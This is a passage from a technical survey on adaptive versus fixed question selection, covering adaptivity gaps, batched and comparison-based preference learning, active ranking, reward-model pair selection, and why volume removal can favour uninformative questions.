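A mailing example shows how the loss arises. A railway company wants a reply from at least one passenger in each of 100 towns. Each letter has a 1% chance of a reply, and the company can afford 10,000 letters. If it has to address them all in advance, its best plan is to send 100 to each town. Each town then has a 37% chance of yielding no reply, so the company hears from about 63 towns on average. If it can wait for each result, it can write to one town until somebody replies and then move on to the next, which gets replies from about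 96 towns on average, or 1.5 times as many. This ratio approaches 1.58 as the number of towns, n, grows, if each letter has a 1/n chance of a reply and the company can afford n² letters.

The proof compares the best policy with a random list that includes each item with the same probability as the policy does. Because the items are independent, earlier results give the policy no information about the state of the item it picks next, so the items on the list are on average in states as good as those of the items the policy picks. The list loses value only through overlap, since it may contain several items that serve the same purpose, while the policy can choose a different kind of item once one of them has worked. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that overlap reduces the value by at most a fraction 1/e, and that some fixed list within the budget does at least as well as the random one.

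Greedy selection can also find a fixed list with at least 63% of the value of the best fixed list, and so at least 40% of the value of the best policy. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give a slower algorithm whose list comes arbitrarily close to 63% of the best policy's value, the same fraction guaranteed for the sequential greedy policy.

The result requires a monotone objective, so it fails if the system subtracts a penalty for each question. Suppose an assistant needs one colleague to approve a booking, and each of many colleagues would approve with probability 0.1. An approval is worth 1, and each message carries a penalty of 0.0948. The best fixed list is a single message, with a net value of 0.0052. Writing to one colleague at a time until somebody approves has a net value of about 0.052, ten times as much. The ratio grows without limit as approvals become rarer and the penalty shrinks to match.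 *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015) notes that Asadpour and Nazerzadeh also use a stronger definition of monotonicity. In their model, an item's state is a number, and a higher number never lowers the objective.

Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, allow states that have no such order and also allow more complicated limits than a fixed number of questions. They require only that the system be allowed to stop any permitted sequence early. Such limits include travel budgets and rules that one test must come before another. The authors prove that the gap is then exactly 2, improving an earlier upper bound of 3.

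The proof uses a fixed list drawn from the best policy's decision tree. Simulated results for the items determine a path through the tree to a leaf, and the items on that path form the list. The real results will usually differ from the simulated ones. To bound the resulting loss, the proof counts both the real and the simulated state of every item toward the policy's value, which can only raise that value. Since the two states have the same distribution, the extra one at most doubles what each item contributes.

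Submodularity matters as well as independence. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) considers a chooser who inspects items with independent values and may then keep only certain combinations of them. If the rules for which items can be inspected and kept are general enough, the gap can grow as fast as (log n/log log n)² for n items.

When the goal is to reach a quota, the gap between adaptive and fixed selection can be large even if the items are independent and the objective is submodular. Suppose the railway company wants to cover 1,000 topics. One long survey form covers all but one, chosen at random, and the company learns which topic it missed only after using the form. Another 1,000 short forms cover one topic each. An adaptive policy always finishes with two forms, while any fixed order needs about 500 on average. With a budget of two forms, however,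 a fixed list covers just over 999 topics on average, so adapting gains almost nothing.

### When the answers come from one person

These theorems do not cover questions about one person's tastes, because the answers are correlated. For example, a reliable passenger who would pay 500 pence would certainly pay 400. The theorems would still not apply if the answers were independent given the reward function, because the assistant does not know that function.

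With correlated items, the gap for a fixed budget can grow in proportion to the number of items. In Asadpour and Nazerzadeh's example, one item shows which of n others contains a prize, and the chooser may pick two items. A chooser who fixes both picks in advance finds the prize with probability at most 2/n, while one who looks at the informative item first can always find it, so the gap is at least n/2.

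That objective is not adaptive submodular, because the right item's expected benefit rises from 1/n of the prize to all of it as observations come in. Golovin and Krause had no lower bound on the fixed-budget gap for adaptive submodular objectives, but Esfandiari and colleagues later proved that no fixed list can guarantee a constant fraction of the best policy's value for them either.

A guessing game shows how this can happen. A system must find a ten-digit code, with all codes equally likely. Each query is a guess at the whole code, and the answer gives the position of the first wrong digit and the correct digit there. The system scores one point for each new position at which a guess first goes wrong, and one point for guessing the code. At the start, every guess has a benefit of 1. A guess's benefit falls to 0 once the answers show that it would first go wrong at a position already counted,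 and the benefit never rises again. The objective is therefore adaptive submodular.

After each answer, a policy can find another guess that is certain to earn 1, so ten guesses always earn 10. A fixed list of ten guesses earns at most about 2.1 on average, because it includes the correct first two digits at most 10% of the time. The ratio is almost 5, and it grows without limit as codes get longer and use more symbols.

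### Asking in rounds

A system can also ask several questions at once and use the answers to choose the next group. For the window-seat surcharge, two rounds take far fewer questions than one. The assistant first asks about 31 amounts spaced 32 pence apart, which narrows the maximum to 32 possibilities. It then asks about the 31 amounts that separate those possibilities, for a total of 62 questions.

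| Rounds | Questions needed | Compared with binary search | 1,024^(1/r) for r rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 102 times | 1,024 |
| 2 | 62 | 6.2 times | 32 |
| 3 | 28 | 2.8 times | 10.1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.5 times | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | the same | 2 |

Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018), in *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, found a similar pattern for independent items and a whole-number quota Q. In each round, their algorithm puts the remaining items in a fixed order and works through them until the objective reaches a target for that round. With r rounds, its expected cost is within a factor of order

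Q^(1/r) × log Q × log(mC)

of the best policy's, where m is the number of items and C is the largest cost of any item. If Q is 1,000, Q^(1/r) is 1,000 for one round, 32 for two and 10 for three.

They also proved that, on some problems, every algorithm with r rounds costs at least on the order of Q^(1/r)/r³ times as much as the best policy. For Q = 1,000, this expression is 1,000 for one round, 4 for two and 0.4 for three, up to an unspecified constant factor. The bound therefore does not rule out that three rounds are nearly as good as unlimited rounds when Q = 1,000. In the problems used to prove the bound, the best policy needs only r + 1 rounds, so one extra round can make a large difference. The survey forms are an extreme case, where a second round reduces the average from about 500 forms to two.

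Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, removed the factor log(mC), which is about 9 for 10,000 items of equal cost. Their algorithm orders items by the share of the remaining gap that each is expected to close, averaged over the possible results of the items before it. It ends a round when the gap has shrunk by a factor of Q^(1/r). With Q = 1,000 and three rounds, the gap is below 100 after the first round, below 10 after the second and zero after the third.

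They have a separate result for correlated answers, which applies to questions about one person's tastes. If there are s possible realizations, the factor is of order

s^(1/r) × (log s + r log Q).

A question's score now also counts the realizations it is expected to rule out, and a round ends when the number of realizations still possible has fallen by a factor of s^(1/r). Some dependence on s is unavoidable, because there are problems where any algorithm with r rounds costs at least on the order of s^(1/r)/(r² log s) times the optimum. When answers are noisy, s can be too large for the bound to help. For example, 20 noisy yes-or-no questions have about a million realizations, so s^(1/r) is about 100 even with three rounds.

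Both papers let the system stop partway through a round, which is possible on a screen but not with a questionnaire sent by post. Agarwal and colleagues point out that if each round is a fixed set and the system must be certain to reach the quota, the last round generally has to include every remaining item. Ghuge and colleagues therefore accept a probability η of missing the quota. Keeping the same number of rounds, r, then multiplies the cost bound by r/η, which is 40 for two rounds and a 5% chance of missing the quota.

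In their experiments, about six rounds did as well as full adaptivity on identification problems with about 400 realizations from real data and 10,000 from synthetic data. On covering problems with about 1,200 independent items, six or seven rounds were nearly as good. Costs were typically within 50% of an information-theoretic lower bound.

Esfandiari and colleagues proved that on the order of log n × log k rounds are enough to achieve almost 63% of the best policy's value, where n is the number of available queries and k is the fixed budget. This holds for any adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular objective. They also showed that no constant fraction of that value can be guaranteed if the number of rounds grows more slowly than log n.

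The saving appears only for large budgets. With a million queries and a budget of 100, log₂ n × log₂ k is about 132, more rounds than questions. With a budget of 10,000 it is about 265, so each round would contain 38 questions on average. These figures leave out the constant in the theorem. The sizes of the rounds also matter, because a policy restricted to batches of fixed size b can lose a factor of order b/log² b in the worst case.

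### Batches of comparisons

In preference learning, questions are usually batched because each one takes time to compute. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied a system that learns how a person wants a robot to behave by asking them to compare pairs of possible movements. Its sequential version uses volume removal, which picks the comparison expected to remove the most unnormalized posterior mass. After every answer, it samples from the new posterior and solves another optimization problem while the person waits. The batch version does this once every b comparisons.

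Picking the b highest-scoring comparisons works poorly because they tend to be near-copies. Bıyık and Sadigh's best method, successive elimination, starts with the 200 highest-scoring comparisons out of 500,000. It then repeatedly discards the lower-scoring of the two most similar comparisons until ten remain.

They prove that both methods remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after asking

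b × ln(1/ε)

times as many questions. The sequential guarantee they start from has the same form without the b. For ε = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3. If the best strategy asks 20 questions, the sequential bound is therefore 60, and the bound for batches of ten is 600.

The factor b comes from the proof's very pessimistic assumption that all but the highest-scoring comparison in each batch remove nothing. The proof applies the sequential guarantee to that comparison, which always remains in the batch because successive elimination discards a comparison only in favour of one with a higher score. The same bound would hold if the other b − 1 questions were irrelevant. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a varied batch to a batch of near-copies, and it does not show that batches are better than asking only the top comparison each time.

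Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, prove the same bound in the same way for another method, which scores a whole batch by how informative its comparisons are and how much they differ from one another. In simulations of four robot tasks, this method learned the reward function significantly better than successive elimination in three and about equally well in the fourth. The tests compared batch methods only with each other, so they do not measure what the system loses by asking questions in batches instead of one at a time.

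Bıyık and Sadigh also tested a sequential version. The table gives the average time in seconds to produce one comparison, using successive elimination for the batches. The last column gives the ratio of batch to sequential comparisons at which both versions would take the same total time, if the person needs ten seconds for each answer.

| Task | One at a time | Batches of ten | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
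| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 times |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 times |
| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 | 7.7 times |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 | 14.1 times |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 | 11.5 times |

If batches really needed ten times as many comparisons, they would be slower overall for driving and Mountain Car. The measured times also exaggerate the benefit of batching, because the batch version chose from a list of movements prepared in advance, while the sequential version searched a continuous range of movements for every question. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this but argue that the sequential version would still be much slower with a prepared list, because it would have to update its posterior samples after every answer.

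In a simple simulated system with noisy answers, the sequential version learned the most per comparison. Successive elimination came next on average. Picking the ten highest-scoring questions was the worst batch method but still beat random questions. The sequential version did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to its optimizer settling on inferior questions. Those two results therefore do not show that batches can be more informative than well-chosen sequential questions.

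Bıyık and Sadigh also tested successive elimination on ten people, who each answered 150 comparisons for the driving and ball-tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. Since early answers are the most informative, Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger as learning slows.

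## How many comparisons a ranking or a utility function takes

In Bıyık and Sadigh's driving task, about 70 answers were enough. Whether that is many or few depends on how many comparisons the best possible policy would take, and counting gives a lower bound. With k yes-or-no answers, a method can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities. There are 100! ways to rank 100 items, so any method needs at least log₂(100!), or about 525, comparisons in the worst case.

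Ordinary sorting comes close to this. If we insert the items one at a time into a ranked list by binary search, we never need more than 573 comparisons. Choosing questions better can save few comparisons unless some rankings are impossible or much less likely than others.

### Rankings from an ideal point

Suppose a passenger has an ideal departure time and ranks trains by how close they leave to that time. Asking whether the passenger prefers the 8:00 train or the 9:00 train shows whether the ideal time is before or after 8:30. With 100 trains there are 4,950 pairs, and if all their midpoints differ, they divide the day into 4,951 intervals. Every ideal time within an interval gives the same ranking, so only 4,951 rankings are possible. Binary search over the midpoints finds the passenger's ranking in at most 13 comparisons.

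Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied this model with d attributes. Each item is a point in d-dimensional space, and its position is known. The person's ideal is another point, whose position is unknown. The answer to a comparison shows on which side of the plane halfway between two items the ideal point lies. Together, the planes for all pairs cut the space into cells, with one ranking per cell. The number of cells for n items satisfies

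Q(n, d) = Q(n − 1, d) + (n − 1) × Q(n − 1, d − 1),

because the last item adds n − 1 planes and each of them cuts Q(n − 1, d − 1) cells in two. Four items in two dimensions, for example, allow 18 of the 24 conceivable rankings.

The table applies this formula to 100 items. The last column assumes each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, so it carries at most 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits.

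| Rankings that can occur | Bits needed | Minimum comparisons, reliable answers | Minimum average, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point, 1 attribute | 12.3 | 13 | 23 |
| Ideal point, 2 attributes | 23.5 | 24 | 44 |
| Ideal point, 5 attributes | 54.3 | 55 | 102 |
| Any ranking | 524.8 | 525 | 988 |

For large n, the number of cells is close to n^(2d) divided by 2^d × d!. Ignoring the divisor and taking the logarithm gives the simpler formula 2d log₂ n, which overstates the minimum. For five attributes, this formula gives 66 bits, or 125 comparisons if 10% of the answers are wrong.

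### Asking only what is not yet implied

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm puts the items in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. It asks the person to compare a new item with an earlier one only if the plane between the two items cuts the cell that contains the ideal point. Otherwise, the earlier answers already imply the result. The algorithm does not score the questions or look for an even split, so it is not a greedy policy in the sense used so far.

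The expected number of questions is of order d log n. In the train example, once the algorithm has ranked 50 trains, the midpoints between pairs of them divide the day into 1,226 intervals. The next train adds 50 midpoints, each of which cuts one interval. If every interval is equally likely to contain the ideal time, the expected number of questions about this train is 50/1,226, or about 0.04. In d dimensions, a new item needs on the order of d/k questions after k items, and summing over all n items gives a total of order d log n.

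The argument's assumption of equal likelihood cannot be exactly right. For 100 trains it would imply an average of at most 9.9 questions, but identifying one of 4,951 equally likely rankings takes at least 12.3 on average. A wide interval is more likely both to contain the ideal time and to be cut, so the true average is higher. Even so, the result fits Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 random items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, in which the number of questions never exceeded twice the counting bound.

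Choosing the comparisons at random in advance is far less efficient. A random set determines the ranking only if it includes every comparison that forms a side of the true ranking's cell, and each cell has at least d sides. With 100 items and five attributes, a random set needs about 4,300 of the 4,950 comparisons to have a 50% chance of determining the ranking.

The theorem relies on the random order and on all possible rankings being about equally likely. The random order makes the first k items a typical sample. An adversary could order the trains so that the midpoint between each new train and some earlier one is very close to the passenger's ideal time, and the algorithm would have to keep asking the passenger for comparisons.

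An adversary who also chooses the items can force any algorithm to make at least n − 1 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak place n items along a parabola in two dimensions, which creates a cell with n − 1 sides. Crossing any side swaps one pair in the ranking, and only a direct comparison of that pair can detect the swap, so an algorithm must compare all n − 1 pairs if the person's ideal point is in this cell. For 100 items, that is 99 comparisons, while the counting bound is 24.

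Such a cell is one of about 12 million, so it hardly affects an average over equally likely rankings. If no ranking is more than c times as likely as under equal probabilities, the bound grows by at most a factor of c. This factor can be large when most people have similar tastes.

### Errors in the answers

If errors are independent each time a question is asked, the algorithm can repeat each question and take the majority answer. For 100 items, a 10% error rate and a 5% chance of a wrong ranking, Jamieson and Nowak's theorem requires asking each question 32 times. With five attributes, this means at least 1,760 answers, compared with the minimum of 102 in the table.

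With persistent noise, no method can guarantee the exact ranking, because two rankings may differ in a single pair whose answer is wrong. To compare trains A and B, Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm asks about A and C and about C and B for several other trains C, and counts each answer as a vote on the order of A and B. If C ranks between A and B, the correct answers are both votes for the true order. Otherwise, the two votes cancel on average. The algorithm skips an item when too few others are near it to provide votes.

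The algorithm takes on the order of d log² n comparisons and gives an approximate ranking. Jamieson and Nowak tested it on people's judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were, using each signal in turn as the ideal point. In a two-dimensional model, it used 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human judgments. Even the model fitted to all the data disagreed with 23%, so most of the error came from describing the signals with two coordinates.

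### Noisy rankings without known attributes

Often no one knows the items' coordinates. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) assumes only that item i beats item j with some fixed, unknown probability and that repeated comparisons are independent. Each item's score τ is its probability of beating another item chosen at random. The paper aims to rank the items by score or find the top k.

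With noisy answers, the number of comparisons needed depends on how close the scores are. By the earlier bound for repeated questions, a majority vote between two items finds the better one with at least 95% probability after 150 comparisons if the better item wins 60% of the time, and after about 15,000 if it wins 51% of the time. A lead over 50% that is ten times smaller takes 100 times as many comparisons.

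Heckel and colleagues' algorithm compares every unresolved item with a random opponent in each round and updates its win rate. When the confidence interval around an item's win rate shows which group it belongs to, the algorithm assigns it to that group and stops testing it. For the top k items, numbered by rank, the number of comparisons is of order

Σ_{i ≤ k} 1/(τ_i − τ_{k+1})² + Σ_{i > k} 1/(τ_k − τ_i)²,

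up to logarithmic factors. Items far from the boundary between the top k and the rest cost little, while those next to it dominate the sum.

For finding the top ten of 100 items with scores spaced 0.005 apart, the sum of inverse squared gaps is about 127,000. A method that chooses pairs at random, regardless of earlier answers, tests every item as thoroughly as the two at the boundary, so its figure is n/(τ_k − τ_{k+1})², or 4 million. Both figures omit logarithmic factors.

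Heckel and colleagues also proved a lower bound with the same sum, so no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions. Even assuming the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as every comparison has a real chance of going either way.

This is consistent with Jamieson and Nowak's result, which is for the ideal-point model. In that model, the items' positions are known and the only unknown is a point with d coordinates. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item its own unknown strength, so 100 items still require learning 100 numbers.

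When answers are almost certain, sorting finds the best item with on the order of n log n comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of n² log n. In simulations with ten items, two algorithms designed for more structured models did better than Heckel and colleagues' algorithm only when some win probabilities were close to 1. When the researchers replaced some of the Bradley–Terry probabilities with random ones, these two algorithms needed many more comparisons and often returned the wrong item.

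In 2011, Ailon studied a different goal, which Heckel and colleagues describe as finding an order that disagrees with as few of the pairwise preferences as possible. This goal still makes sense when the preferences contain cycles that no ranking can satisfy.

### Locating the ideal point itself

A ranking of 100 trains only narrows the ideal departure time to an interval. To recommend a train that isn't on the list, the assistant needs the ideal time itself. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) studied how accurately comparisons can locate such an ideal point in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*.

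They assume that the point is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. After i comparisons, whatever the selection rule, the mean squared error is at least

d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe).

The bound holds because a small error requires low entropy, and i answers provide at most i bits of information. The link between error and entropy comes from the fact that a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance. Halving the typical distance from the true point therefore takes at least d more comparisons, where d is the number of attributes. With four attributes, the typical error after 20 comparisons is at least 0.015.

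Canal and colleagues say that sharp bounds for greedy information gain are difficult to obtain in this model. They instead analysed a simpler rule that also looks only one question ahead. It picks a comparison whose two answers are equally likely and whose plane cuts across the direction in which the posterior is widest. The rule needs on the order of

d log(1/ε) + (d² / (εκ²)) × log(1/ε)

comparisons to shrink the posterior to size ε, where ε is roughly the variance per dimension and κ is the lowest reliability of any comparison asked.

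Without noise, the second term disappears and the first matches the lower bound that holds for every rule. With noise, the second term dominates when high accuracy is required. Halving the typical error divides ε by four, which multiplies the second term by slightly more than four. Once the posterior is small, any query that splits it evenly involves two options the person likes almost equally, so the answer is nearly random. Canal and colleagues suspect that the lower bound, which has no such term, should include one.

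This result has two other limits. The proof assumes that the system can construct any comparison. It also measures the posterior by its volume, but a long, thin posterior can have a small volume while one attribute remains very uncertain.

For large catalogues, Canal and colleagues propose a rule that selects planes through the middle of the posterior, which avoids estimating the answer probabilities for each pair. With four attributes, 1,000 posterior samples and 10,000 candidate pairs, this reduces the computation from about 40 million operations to about 180,000, ignoring constants.

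They tested the rules on a map of 10,000 foods, built from 958,479 human judgments of similarity, with simulated people answering 80 questions each. Both rules located the ideal point about as well as greedy information gain and clearly better than random questions. The rules also outperformed a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm that repeated each question and took the majority answer. Random questions outperformed that version too, because the system used a model of the noise to interpret the answers to them. The methods ranked in the same order when the simulated noise did not match the model.

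### When a few answers imply the rest

Sometimes the assistant needs to know only which items a person would accept. It can ask for a label ("Do you like this restaurant?") or a comparison ("Which of these two do you like more?"). *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) introduced the inference dimension to determine when comparisons make learning the labels much faster.

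The inference dimension is the smallest k such that, whatever the person's tastes, any set of k items contains one whose label is implied by the answers to all queries about the other k − 1. Suppose a passenger accepts surcharges only up to some limit. Of any three surcharges, two must have the same label, and the label of one implies that of the other. For example, a passenger who accepts 300 pence also accepts 200. Two surcharges are not enough, because the passenger may accept the lower and refuse the higher, and then neither label implies the other. The inference dimension is therefore 3.

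A small inference dimension k leads to an efficient algorithm. Among any 2k items, fewer than k can have labels that the answers about the other items do not imply, since k such items would violate the definition. So if the system asks every query about 2k − 1 random items, the answers imply the label of another random item with probability above one half. Each round determines the labels of about half the remaining items, so 1,000 items take about ten rounds. The system chooses the items in each round at random, not greedily.

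If the system can ask only for labels, the inference dimension can be infinite even in two dimensions. Suppose the items lie on a circle and a straight line separates those the person likes from those they dislike. The line may cut off a single item, and the labels of all the others would not reveal which side that item is on, so the system may have to ask about every item.

Comparisons solve this problem in two dimensions. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019), Kane and colleagues showed that with comparisons, about log(1/ε) queries are enough to label all but a fraction ε of the items correctly, ignoring smaller factors. In three or more dimensions, the inference dimension is infinite again, and the worst case needs on the order of 1/ε queries. For ε = 0.001, log(1/ε) is about 10 and 1/ε is 1,000.

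The 2019 paper avoids the worst case by averaging over random sets of items, much as Jamieson and Nowak did with rankings. A random set of n items may contain no item whose label is implied by the others, but under mild conditions on the distribution of items, the probability of this falls faster than exponentially in n. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses the same average to design efficient algorithms for problems whose inference dimension is infinite.

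### Choosing pairs of responses for a language model

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's comparisons of them. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, ask how many comparisons it takes to correctly predict the preferred response in every pair in a fixed pool.

For each pair of responses, the vector z contains the differences between their features. The true reward difference is zᵀθ, where θ is an unknown vector of weights, and answers to comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. A prediction is correct if the estimated reward difference has the same sign as the true one.

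Standard designs try to make the estimates precise. G-optimal design, for example, reduces the largest uncertainty about any pair. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste questions. An estimate of 2 ± 1 already settles which response is better, while an estimate of 0.1 ± 0.3 does not, although it is more precise. They therefore choose the share λ of questions for each pair to minimize

max zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)²,

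where the maximum is over all pairs and H(λ) is the information that an average answer provides about θ. The numerator measures the uncertainty about a pair's reward difference, and the denominator is the square of that difference. The lowest achievable value, ρ*, measures how hard the pool is.

Suppose there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, so an answer about one doesn't help with the others. The true reward difference is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. The best allocation puts 44% of the questions on the last pair and gives ρ* ≈ 900. An allocation that makes all the estimates equally precise gives about 51,000. The required number of answers is proportional to these values, so the second allocation needs about 56 times as many.

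The best allocation depends on θ, which the system does not know. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm gets a rough estimate in a warm-up phase and then works in rounds. In each round, it optimizes the allocation for the pairs that are still unresolved, collects answers, and drops the pairs whose estimated difference is clearly above or below zero. At the end, it asks all the questions from these rounds again, because its confidence interval is valid only for questions chosen without looking at the answers.

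The number of answers is at most of order ρ* up to logarithmic factors, plus several terms that do not depend on the reward differences in the same way. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method can do much better than the ρ* term if the reward differences are bounded. In the example, any method that works on all such problems with a 5% chance of failure needs at least about 3,000 answers on average.

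But the other terms can be enormous. With the constants in the paper, the warm-up phase alone would take more than 200 million answers in this example. The theorem shows which pairs need more questions, but it does not give a realistic estimate of how many questions to ask in total.

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule is much simpler. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

(width of the confidence interval on each side) − |estimated reward difference|,

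which is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. The paper has no general bound for this rule. It proves one only for d pairs with unrelated features, where all the reward differences are 1 except for one small difference ε. The greedy rule then needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers, while always asking about the most uncertain pair takes d/ε². The proof uses the same confidence interval as before, although the greedy rule does look at the answers. A slightly wider interval would fix this in such a simple case.

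Active preference optimization (APO), which Nirjhar Das and co-authors published in 2025, always selects the most uncertain pair to ask about. According to Zhao and Jun, APO's guarantee covers every problem but does not improve on easy ones. After T answers, the error is at most of order d/√T, so halving it takes four times as many answers. The error is the most reward lost on any prompt by picking the response that the learned model scores highest. A model that always ranks the best of three responses first has no error by this measure, even if it puts the other two in the wrong order. The two bounds therefore measure different things, and neither implies the other.

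Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between helpful and harmless responses. They trained a linear reward model on features from a small language model, Gemma 2, which they kept fixed, and collected answers in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of preferences in unseen pairs than five alternatives, including APO, random selection and D-optimal design, which minimizes the volume of the uncertainty about θ. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly. Asking about the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but caught up later. Zhao and Jun report the benefit as higher accuracy for a given number of answers, not as a percentage of answers saved. Each pair in the dataset has only one recorded answer, so the noise was persistent, whereas the theory assumes that a repeated question gets a fresh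 answer.

In another test, the learned reward models picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the choices. The greedy rule did better on average than all five alternatives, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

A simulation tested the main algorithm on 100 pairs with 15 features, using 75 answers in place of the long warm-up. With budgets of about 10,000 and 20,000 answers, the algorithm settled more pairs than any alternative. Asking about the pairs closest to a tie did worst, because the 40 hardest pairs had similar features and answers about them gave little information about the others.

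## Why the guarantees fail for rewards learned from people

Zhao and Jun have no general bound for the greedy rule that did best on their human data. In contrast, a theorem shows that volume removal, a greedy rule from robotics, is near-optimal, but a robot using it could meet all the theorem's assumptions and still learn nothing from repeated questions.

### The argument for volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) teaches a simulated car how a person would like it to drive. The person watches two drives and picks the better one. The reward is a weighted sum of a drive's features, so the unknown is the weight vector w.

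After each answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each set of weights w by the probability that someone with those weights would give that answer. Volume removal skips the usual step of rescaling the results to add up to 1, so their total, called the volume, shrinks with every answer. The robot asks the person to make the comparison expected to remove the most volume.

The case for this rule is that the removed volume is adaptive submodular and the robot maximizes it greedily. By Golovin and Krause's theorem for a fixed budget, the robot therefore removes nearly as much volume as the best possible policy. This supposedly means that the robot also learns the person's reward function nearly as fast as possible.

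The first step is correct. Suppose the two answers to a comparison would leave volumes a and b. These sum to the current volume because the two answers' probabilities sum to 1 for every w. The expected removal is 2ab/(a + b), the same formula as for reliable answers. Further answers can only lower a and b, so the expected removal never rises.

Bıyık and Sadigh state the resulting theorem as follows: greedy selection removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after ln(1/ε) times as many questions. Their proof and a later one for information gain make these assumptions between them:

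- the robot chooses from a finite set of comparisons, or from a sample that represents the continuous space without error;
- it samples exactly from the posterior over the weights;
- it finds the comparison with the highest score;
- the person's answers follow the assumed noise model.

Real systems rarely meet all four exactly. But the last step of the argument, from volume to learning, fails even when they all hold.

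### Two identical options

Let P be the probability, averaged over the current posterior, that the person picks the first option. That answer removes a share 1 − P of the volume and the other answer removes P, so the expected share is

2P(1 − P).

This is largest at P = 1/2. When answers are reliable, that value means the question splits the hypotheses evenly, but when answers are noisy, it can also mean that the person is answering at random.

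Take the rail passenger with eight equally likely hypotheses, one point for each taste satisfied, and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model:

| Comparison | Share of volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same journey twice | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Morning or evening, otherwise identical | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| Morning, window, fast or evening, aisle, scenic | 0.50 | 0.30 bits |
| The same, with a two-point surcharge on the first | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |

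Volume removal scores the useless question as high as the most informative one, and higher than the one with the surcharge. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved the general result that a question with K options removes at most a share 1 − 1/K of the volume on average, and that K copies of one option reach this limit. Their printed proof averages the squared probabilities, whereas the objective squares the average probabilities, but the limit is the same. Bıyık and Sadigh's version scores a comparison by the smaller of its two possible removals, and this score is also largest at P = 1/2.

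Suppose the assistant shows the same journey twice in each of 20 questions, so the model treats each answer as a coin toss. The volume left after any series of answers is the probability that the model gave to that series. Here that is 2^−20, so the assistant has removed 99.9999% of the volume. No policy with 20 two-answer questions can remove more on average. This policy is therefore optimal, as the theorem allows, even though the assistant's posterior is still the prior.

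The bound is also very easy to meet. For ε = 0.05, it guarantees that 60 greedy questions will remove at least 95% as much volume as the best 20 questions, but just five coin tosses, each halving the volume, would remove about 97% of it.

The cause is the same as in Chen and colleagues' example, where the uncorrected link rule chose a coin toss. Volume removal measures progress towards identifying the realization, which includes every random answer the person would give. When the journeys are identical, all of that progress comes from learning these random answers.

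Sadigh and colleagues nevertheless found that their car learned faster with active query selection than with non-active methods. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing the score, which has many local peaks. The search usually stops at one where the two options differ. Meeting the third assumption in the list would therefore do harm, because a perfect optimizer could return identical options.

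An "about equal" button helps only partly, because volume removal would still choose a question with two identical options over a much better one. In Bıyık and colleagues' model of such a button, with their setting for the smallest difference a person notices, someone who sees two identical options presses it 46% of the time. The question then removes 0.64 of the volume on average, just under the limit of 0.67 for three answers. A better question, which splits the hypotheses into two equal groups, each predicting a different answer with certainty, removes only 0.50.

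### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain. Following Houlsby and colleagues, they computed it as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. This favours questions that the person finds easy to answer but whose answers the robot cannot predict. A question with identical options scores zero, the lowest possible value. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

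They tested both rules on 100 random reward functions in each of four simulated tasks. Learning was faster with information gain in all four, with and without the "about equal" button. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions than to the other rule's, and the difference was greatest early on. They gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to its questions than to random ones.

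In the user study, 15 people took part in the driving and ball-tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one.

- People rated the questions from information gain as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005).
- Volume removal produced several questions whose options people could not tell apart. The difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005).
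- In those two tasks, people then compared the behaviour that each rule had led to and significantly preferred the result of information gain (p < 0.05).

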